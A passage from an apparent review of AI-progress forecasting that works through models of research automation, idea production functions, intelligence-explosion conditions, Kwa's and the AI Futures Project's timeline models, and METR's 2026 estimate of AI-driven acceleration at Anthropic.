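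Other measurements point to the same narrowing. Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly keywords were used in each year's papers with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every keyword is equally common. It was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. More than half of researchers' moves between AI, computer systems and theory were into AI. Citations also became more concentrated. This is the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, but it doesn't settle that argument, because his test compares papers from the same year across different fields, while this figure covers citations within computer science to papers of all ages.

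However, counting nouns measures progress only indirectly. A word can disappear because researchers have renamed an idea or no longer need to mention it, and one new idea can matter more than many others. AI also improved faster on most of Epoch AI's measures while the number of active ideas was falling. The study is therefore poor evidence that current methods are about to stop improving. It is more relevant to how soon they could be replaced, because a field that has abandoned most of its alternatives may take longer to find a successor.

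Even that loss may be reversible. Lu and colleagues found similar cycles in structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. After DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict those shapes, the number of active ideas rose much more than the number of new ones, probably because researchers returned to problems they had nearly given up on. AI could do the same for its own field if it made abandoned approaches easy enough to retry. If it doesn't, and each wave of AI research ends sooner than the last, forecasters should expect the steady trends of the past decade to give way to bursts of progress with pauses between waves.

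## Forecasting when AI does part of the research

Most of the models described so far take research effort as given. Companies hire people and buy computers, and progress follows. Once AI does some of the research, effort also depends on progress, because better AI means better researchers or more of them. A forecast then has to include this feedback, and the right equation depends on how much of the research AI does.

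For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would speed up people's coding, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and eventually run whole research cycles. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, with academics more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company partway along this path. The company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but has no system that can design its own successor without people.

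### AI as an assistant

Suppose that a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and that AI takes over tasks that used to fill 50 of them. If the researcher spends almost no time on those tasks any more, the project takes 50 hours and the researcher finishes twice as many. When AI takes over tasks that filled a share f of working time,

speed = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does its tasks almost instantly, speed doubles when f is 50%, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Each additional percentage point of automation adds more speed than the last, so going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, just as going from zero to 50% does. If AI does its tasks only ten times as fast as people, 90% automation gives a speed of 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3 times the original.

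The share f has to be a share of time, but companies often publish other measures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, having AI write 80% of it frees 24% of their time and makes them 1.3 times as fast. A more useful figure is the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An f of 26% implies that research goes 1.35 times as fast, or less once the time spent on supervision is counted.

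### When tasks can partly replace one another

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each task. Researchers have more freedom than that. If running simulations becomes almost free, they can run thousands of them and spend less time working out in advance which ones are worth running. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how far such swaps can go. For σ below 1, Tadepalli derives an upper limit on speed, which research approaches as AI's work becomes abundant:

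maximum speed = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at zero, no swaps are possible and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − f).

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |

If σ is 1 or more, there is no upper limit, because enough automated work can make up for any shortage of other work.

These limits apply when AI's contribution costs almost nothing. Ben Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, models the case where machines improve by a finite amount and a laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people. In his main example, machines already do half of all research tasks and take a third of the budget, and the bottleneck parameter θ is −1 (equivalent to σ = 0.5). The table applies his formula to different amounts of further automation. The last three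 columns show how many times as fast progress becomes, depending on how much more productive machines are at the tasks they do.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | No more productive | 10 times as productive | No limit on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

Progress becomes much faster only when AI takes over a large share of the tasks and is also much better at them. Even infinitely capable machines would have to take over slightly more than half of the work people do now to make progress ten times as fast. If they took over no new work, progress could be at most 2.25 times as fast. That limit would fall to 1.44 times if AI could do only half of the machines' present work and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges still did the rest.

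The evidence for a θ of −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared the output of teams with different members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical estimate was about −1. The study measured how well one person can make up for another, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that a computer can run a large statistical regression in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not advance millions of times faster than it used to.

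The example shows that making one task effortless can achieve little, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that takes over many tasks at once. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as mathematics and software design. AI research partly fits this description, but its ideas need testing on expensive computers.

### AI as a replacement workforce

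If AI can do all the research, its contribution no longer has a ceiling set by human tasks. The question becomes whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Take the idea production function from earlier:

growth rate of A = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

Here θ is again the constant that sets the units. Suppose that a company has a fixed stock of computers and uses them to run AI researchers. When software efficiency, A, doubles, the same computers can run twice as many, so research effort, E, is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E gives

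growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without more people or computers. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Since r is λ ÷ β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

With the exponents from the earlier example, 0.75 and 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 19%. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 5.2 years, and the last takes two and a half months. With the exponents that Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess, where r is 0.83, each doubling takes 6% longer than the one before, so ten doublings take 13 years.

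Automation can therefore make a large difference even when r is below 1. With the difficulty exponent from chess and a workforce that never grew, the same ten doublings would take 67 years. When r is near 1, progress speeds up or slows down only gradually, so the values of the exponents matter more to a forecast of ten doublings than whether their ratio is above or below 1.

The condition also leaves out the workforce's initial size. Chan and colleagues estimate it from the amount of text that AI models can produce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error in the tokens-per-task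 figure. This estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its computing for research and none for customers. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would also apply long before the workforce reached 20 million.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use the same equation to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the present pace, nine doublings take

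4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks.

The estimate holds only if AI does all of the research, r stays at its present level while software becomes about 500 times as efficient, and neither data nor computing for experiments runs short. The number of effective researchers must also rise in proportion to software efficiency. That is plausible when better software lets a company run more copies of a model, but much less certain when it produces a more capable model, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth.

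The 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β, but past data mainly show their ratio. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. If λ is 0.75 and r stays the same, β is 0.54, and reaching the tenfold pace takes 30 months. With a λ of 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found across the economics literature, it takes about nine years and 60 doublings, far more improvement than anyone has reason to expect from software. If the first doubling takes 8.4 months, as in an older estimate for language models, the original 17 months becomes 32. A tenfold pace within a year and a half is possible on these assumptions, but near the fast end of what an r of 1.4 allows.

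### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

People still do much of the research, so a forecaster also needs a condition that applies before full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow an improvement once around the loop. They multiply three elasticities:

- how much more efficient software becomes when research effort rises, after allowing for harder ideas (this is r)
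- how much more capable AI becomes when software is more efficient
- how much research effort rises when AI is more capable

If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or computing. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that this requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for gains of 15%.

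On these figures the feedback was too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, although Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. The 9% may be too high, since engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a note on an earlier version, two of the economists, who work at METR, call the calibration very loose and a first draft (METR, 2026). They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

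AI can speed up progress even below this threshold. The calculation holds staff and computing fixed to test whether the loop could run by itself. In practice both are growing, and AI adds to the progress they bring.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

A company can get more research from AI by widening the range of tasks the AI can do or by running more AI on the same computers. Tadepalli argues that the company must do both fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

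If AI becomes vastly more efficient but can still do only 90% of the tasks, then with a σ of 0.5, research can never go more than 100 times as fast, however many AI researchers the company runs. A workforce at this ceiling makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find. If AI instead learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, and the computers can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, the company has its human staff plus 1,000. This workforce stays the same size, so its progress also slows as ideas get harder to find.

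To turn this into conditions, Tadepalli describes what happens when the level of AI technology rises by 1%. AI does η% more research for each unit of computing, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns are the number of times AI's research output per unit of computing doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns measure the same thing for the ceiling set by human-only tasks. A higher σ makes the second condition easier to meet, because researchers can work around the tasks AI cannot do.

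The efficiency returns are Tadepalli's earlier estimate of r, 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The capability returns need a new calculation, since nobody has a list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.
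- About 46% of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing.
- In the 96 METR tasks that professionals completed against the clock, task lengths are spread so that each doubling of the horizon covers about 60% of the work still left to people.
- From software alone, the human-only share therefore shrinks at a continuous rate of about 1.16 a year, to less than a third of its size in twelve months.
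- With a σ of 0.61 and research staff growing at 0.86 a year, the required rate is 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.34.

Before rounding, capability returns are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. They seem to be well above the threshold, while efficiency returns are barely above it.

The large margin depends on two uncertain inputs. The capability returns would be about 1.35 if tasks could not replace one another at all, about 1.4 if each doubling of the horizon covered only 30% of the remaining work (the low end of Tadepalli's range), and about 0.5 if both were true. The task lengths are a particular concern because METR chose the tasks to test AI models, not to represent what AI researchers do. If real research includes more months-long projects, each doubling of the horizon covers less of it.

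Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli says that the 49% is not the chance of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, and those estimates are poor.

The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

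The model omits the computing needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task. Forecasters who expect superhuman research taste to drive progress would therefore say that the model leaves out the main source of progress.

### Ideas within an agent's reach

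The equations so far treat ideas as interchangeable, so enough mediocre research can match any amount of brilliant research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) drops this assumption. It compares AI agents to orchard robots that pick quickly but reach only the lower branches, and human researchers to people who pick slowly but can reach every apple.

Let h be the share of ideas within the agents' reach. Suppose that agents find those ideas ten times as fast as people for the same money, and measure spending in units that would let people working alone find 63% of all the ideas. If a laboratory spends x on people and y on agents,

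ideas remaining = h × e^(−x − 10y) + (1 − h) × e^(−x)

The first term covers the ideas that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can. If h is 0.6 and the laboratory spends 0.26 on agents alone, it finds 0.6 × (1 − e^(−2.6)), or about 56% of the ideas. If it spends the same amount on people, it finds 1 − e^(−0.26), or 23%. But agents alone cannot find more than 60%, so spending a second 0.26 on them adds only four percentage points, whereas spending it on people adds ten. The laboratory should therefore switch to people at about this point.

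People working alone would have had to spend 0.81 units to find 56% of the ideas, so the agents save the laboratory 0.55 units of spending. Once people take over again, they find the same percentage of the remaining ideas per unit as before, so the laboratory stays 0.55 units ahead of its old path but does not pull further ahead. AI that makes every researcher faster, by contrast, produces a lasting increase in speed.

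New models make one-time jumps hard to distinguish from a lasting speedup, because each model brings a further jump. If each release brings a jump worth six months of human research, and releases come every three months, the jump together with the researchers' own three months of work gives the laboratory nine months of progress in three. A chart would show progress at three times the old pace, just as if AI had made every researcher three times as fast. The difference would appear only if better models stopped arriving. With jumps alone, progress would then fall back to the human pace, although researchers would still have all their AI agents.

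Agents can also pick the ideas that make the next agents taller. In Cunningham and Shetty's simple version, progress sustains itself without people if this product is above 1:

ideas gained per unit of extra reach × extra reach gained per idea

Suppose one more percentage point of reach exposes 2% of all ideas, and each 1% of ideas adds 0.6 points of reach to the next model. The product is 1.2, so a gain of 10 points leads to gains of 12 and then 14.4. If ideas are sparser higher up and each point exposes only 1.5%, the product is 0.9, and the gains shrink to 9 and then 8.1. Agents could therefore accelerate for several generations and then stall at a height where few ideas remain. For gains to keep growing on METR's measure, each doubling of the time horizon must lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.

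Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and describe another way it could happen. If two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process no longer needs any computing. They expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with new model designs.

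### Did later models reach higher?

In April 2026 the evidence was consistent with AI agents finding mainly the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, in which an agent spent two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Most of the changes that worked were adjustments to existing settings.

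A public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible shows the same pattern. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and AI helped with four of them. Two of those four improvements saved about 1% each, with techniques any good programmer would recognize. Muon, a new training method that people devised for the contest, saved 21% and has since been used to train some of the largest open models. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent can contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem before it stops making progress.

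Agents have since taken on much more. The share of work that Anthropic's models complete with little supervision has risen to 26%, and most of that rise came after that spring. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working by themselves have also found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research than human experts did. But some ideas are still out of reach. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

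These results count against any forecast that treated the limits of early-2026 agents as fixed. They are consistent with the forecasting model, which predicts that a new generation will solve problems the last one could not. Its distinctive prediction is that a given AI model's gains run out quickly, however much a company spends on it. A company could test that by giving the same AI model ten times as long on a problem it has already worked on, then comparing the extra gain with what a newer one achieves from the same starting point.

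### Does experiment computing set the limit?

An AI company with millions of automated researchers would still have to share its computers among their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which is separate from the elasticity between tasks. Whitfill and Wu show that it changes the condition for accelerating progress after full automation:

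| Elasticity between labour and computing | Condition for acceleration with computing fixed |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

In the middle case, a weight of one-third on labour means that r must be above 3. The condition in the last row contradicts almost all the evidence on research productivity, so an elasticity below 1 would practically rule out an explosion from software alone.

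An elasticity of substitution below one between computing and labour would not rule out a large speedup. If computing takes two-thirds of a company's research budget, and the company gets unlimited free labour but no more computers, the maximum increase in its effective research effort is 1.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, fivefold at 0.8 and more than 25-fold at 0.89.

Whitfill and Wu derived two conflicting estimates of this elasticity from how four AI companies responded to prices over a decade, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Over the decade, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The higher estimate, 2.58, means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, companies use six times as much computing per employee. On this reading, the companies have been replacing labour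 with computing, which suggests that labour could also replace computing.

The conclusion reverses if researchers need experiments at the scale of the largest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive, even relative to pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises probably have no good replacement for it, and the estimate falls to −0.10, or effectively zero. The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the price is measured per unit of computing or per full-scale experiment.

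Both estimates are less certain than their small standard errors suggest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training. Under that assumption the number of full-scale experiments never changes, so there is almost no variation from which to estimate how companies trade experiments against labour. They acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third figure is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs.

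The higher estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. It stays above 1 when Whitfill and Wu use only DeepMind's records or only the years since 2020, but a different way of calculating the price lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. A forecaster therefore cannot determine from these data whether limited computing power would stop an explosion.

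How severe the shortage of computing for experiments becomes depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this kind would only delay the shortage, but if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests, the shortage might never become severe. More efficient software would not help by itself as long as each new model used all the computing available for training, because a full-scale experiment would still take as much computing as before.

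### The time it takes to train a model

Even with enough computers, a new model takes time to train, and it cannot help with research until it is running. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more, but their 17-month calculation leaves out this delay. By the ninth doubling, software efficiency doubles in about two weeks, so developers could not train a new model from scratch each time.

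*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the loop. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. When r is above 1, they therefore imply that AI progress reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum, however large each generation's gain is, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

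Ord discusses an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose that AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first 3.75 years are unchanged, but after that the speed grows at a constant rate of 16-fold a year indefinitely.

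Growth can keep accelerating despite a fixed generation time if each generation brings a larger gain than the last. Developers can also shorten that time by making training more efficient, or by improving a model after its main training run, which takes much less time. Nobody has measured how much of AI progress could come from these two methods. The delay has little effect on a forecast while software efficiency takes several months to double, but a large one once the predicted doubling time falls to a few weeks. Dates from that part of a forecast are probably too early unless the forecast includes the time it takes to train the next AI.

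## Two complete forecasting models, run step by step

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 uses 33 parameters to combine research effort, software progress and the automation of research in one forecast. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, found that model very complex and too sensitive to the time horizon, so he spent about 15 hours building one with eight parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* presented Kwa's model in February 2026. Anyone can make a first pass through it with a calculator, and doing so makes the larger model easier to follow.

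### Kwa's two equations

The first equation gives the speed at which software improves, and the second gives the share of AI research that AI can do:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, which the earlier equations called A, and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses for time horizons.

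The first line is the idea production function with effort split into labour and computing. The exponent α measures the returns to labour and ζ the returns to computing, so α + ζ corresponds to λ. Dividing L by 1 − f applies the earlier rule for partly automated work, in which people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. AI's own labour does not appear because Kwa assumes AI finishes its tasks so quickly that nobody waits for it.

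The parameter v measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for AI to go from automating 50% of tasks to automating 73%. If 1/v is 2.5, that factor is about 12.

| Input | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
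| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Human researchers (L) | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing (C) | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa describes these as basically educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. The simulations draw each uncertain value at random from its range, and values near the peak of the distribution are more likely to be drawn than those at the ends.

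### A first pass by hand

For a rough date, suppose that software efficiency keeps growing fivefold a year and computing 2.6-fold. Suppose also that AI could do 40% of research tasks at the start of 2026 and that 1/v is 2.5. The logistic curve becomes a straight line when automation is measured in log odds, ln(f ÷ (1 − f)), so the calculation is short:

- Effective compute grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, and ln 13 is 2.565.
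- The log odds therefore rise by 2.565 ÷ 2.5, or 1.03 a year.
- They start at ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = −0.41 and must reach ln(0.99 ÷ 0.01) = 4.60, a gap of 5.00.
- Closing the gap takes 5.00 ÷ 1.03, or about 4.9 years, which gives late 2030.

Going from 90% to 99% takes 2.3 of those years, so the forecast date depends heavily on the choice of 99% as the target. Someone who thinks a company could do without its researchers at 90% would get a date in mid-2028.

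### What changes the date in the full model

The first pass keeps software growth constant at fivefold a year. In the full model, that rate changes as researchers, computing, automation and difficulty all increase. The midpoints of Kwa's ranges for the exponents are about 0.21 for α, 0.69 for ζ and 0.65 for β. After one year, the company has twice as many researchers, and each works on a smaller set of remaining tasks, so effective labour is 3.4 times as large. Raised to the power of 0.21, that multiplies the growth rate by only 1.29. The extra computing multiplies it by 1.93, and the increased difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.37. Together, the three factors multiply the growth rate by 0.92.

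Software efficiency then grows about 4.4-fold a year instead of fivefold. Growth stays near that pace until 2029, when Kwa assumes that hiring and computing slow down, and has fallen to threefold a year by the start of 2031. With these values, the model reaches 99% automation in autumn 2031, almost a year later than in the first pass. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of its range, the date moves to late 2032.

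Kwa's simulations also have a median in 2032. The date is most sensitive to β and 1/v. A β of 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Changing 1/v alone moves the median past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. At 3.6, AI needs 37 times as much effective compute to go from half the tasks to 73% of them. David Rein, Kwa's colleague at METR, puts 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, a range that leans towards later dates.

Changing labour's share of the returns hardly changes the predicted date, because computing and effective labour are both growing quickly and the change only shifts weight from one to the other. The small exponent on labour also limits how much automation speeds up research. Even at 99% automation, when each remaining task gets a hundred times as many people, research goes only 2.6 times as fast as it would with no automation and the same computing.

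Kwa chose three assumptions to push the date later: AI never does 100% of the work, research tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, and only faster-growing inputs can make AI ability grow faster than exponentially. Even so, most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

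That is a strong conclusion to draw from guessed inputs. Kwa would like to test the model on data from before 2026, but this is probably impossible because AI did so little research before 2025. Someone who accepts these ranges should expect 99% automation in the early 2030s, but the model is much weaker evidence that the ranges are right, and forecasters cannot yet estimate v well from records of past progress.

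### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the same kind of equations but treats coding and research taste as separate skills. It divides the future into stages but uses the same formulas in each.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. How long the stage lasts depends mainly on how much effective compute such an AI requires and how quickly effective compute grows. Growth slows if companies run short of chips, money or recruits, and speeds up as AI takes over more coding. AI can automate all coding in this model, unlike in Kwa's, because the automation curve levels off at 105% by default instead of 100%. The ceiling is above 100% because the model's developers expect AI eventually to do every coding task better than people.

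Those five points matter because a curve that levels off at 105% reaches 100% when a curve that levels off at 100% has only reached 95%. In the hand calculation, the higher ceiling would give complete automation after 3.4 years, before the lower ceiling would give 99% automation.

In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. Fast automated coding shortens this stage, but computing power limits the gain because a company can write code for more experiments than it can run. The stage is also shorter if the first Automated Coder already has good taste or if taste improves quickly. Better taste raises the value of every experiment. In August 2026, Lifland's central estimate was that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's.

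In the third stage, once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI ability can take less time than the last, even with no new computers. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. In some simulations, AI advances from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in a few months, while in others the acceleration fades.

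In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the time needed to train a new model with the latest methods, which makes very fast third stages less likely.

### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

The hardest number to choose is the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. In the original version, the forecaster chose a time horizon long enough for an Automated Coder and extended METR's trend until it reached that horizon. Kokotajlo had required AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three years. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo lowered that to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. This change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo adopted in the same update.

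Nobody knows which horizon is enough, or whether any finite horizon is. The forecast date also depends heavily on how much the trend curves upward. The group added uplift and revenue in August because of these weaknesses.

Uplift has a clearer target, because an Automated Coder is by definition AI that a company values more than its entire coding staff. The full model fits an automation curve to the present uplift and the rate at which uplift's excess over 1 is doubling. That curve gives the capability required for an Automated Coder. The simple version described earlier, in which Kokotajlo extends the doubling from an uplift of 2 to one of 20, gives May 2028. His full model gives a date about five months earlier. In it, AI speeds up its own development, and the excess doubles faster as automation nears completion.

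The weak point is the measurement of uplift. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later survey, was well ahead of the company's long-term trend. If employees always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the starting level is too high.

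The low end comes from experiments with software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR distrusts its own recent result. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment lost the people whom AI probably helps most. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, and the researchers could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The resulting uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 is probably too low, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

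The group fits an exponential curve relating the leading developer's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster then chooses the revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder. This choice is again largely a guess, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company devotes to customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the three calculations share the rest of the model, including the growth of computing and the speedup from automation, and one person chose the inputs for all of them.

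### Where judgment enters

The forecasters adjust their models' results using their own judgment. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland moved the median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and leaves out a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had similarly moved the previous model's output from December 2028 to 2030, and by late 2025 thought the later date had been the better one.

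In August 2026 Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which seemed overconfident to him, so he lowered it to 60%. Kokotajlo changed very little, moving the model's date by just one month. These are the medians that came out of the whole process:

| Forecast of the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | No forecast |
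| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August medians are about two years apart, but the late ends of the forecasts differ far more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Both forecasters use the same equations, so nearly all of that gap comes from their choice of inputs and the adjustments afterwards.

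### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until METR's assessment of Anthropic became available in November 2026, the forecasters had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up a whole company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. The team saw internal data on test scores, training computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

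The central measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models. That would make the later rise look too steep, and 1.9 would be an overestimate. Another is that competitors tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to distrust the 1.4.

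Unreleased models strengthen the case that the pace of progress has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The internal models make that view hard to defend, but a smaller change of pace still fits. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the scores quite well. How much of the gain came from the jump matters for a forecast, because the jump would not repeat every year.

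*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, so the guess requires AI's share to have grown a great deal within a year.

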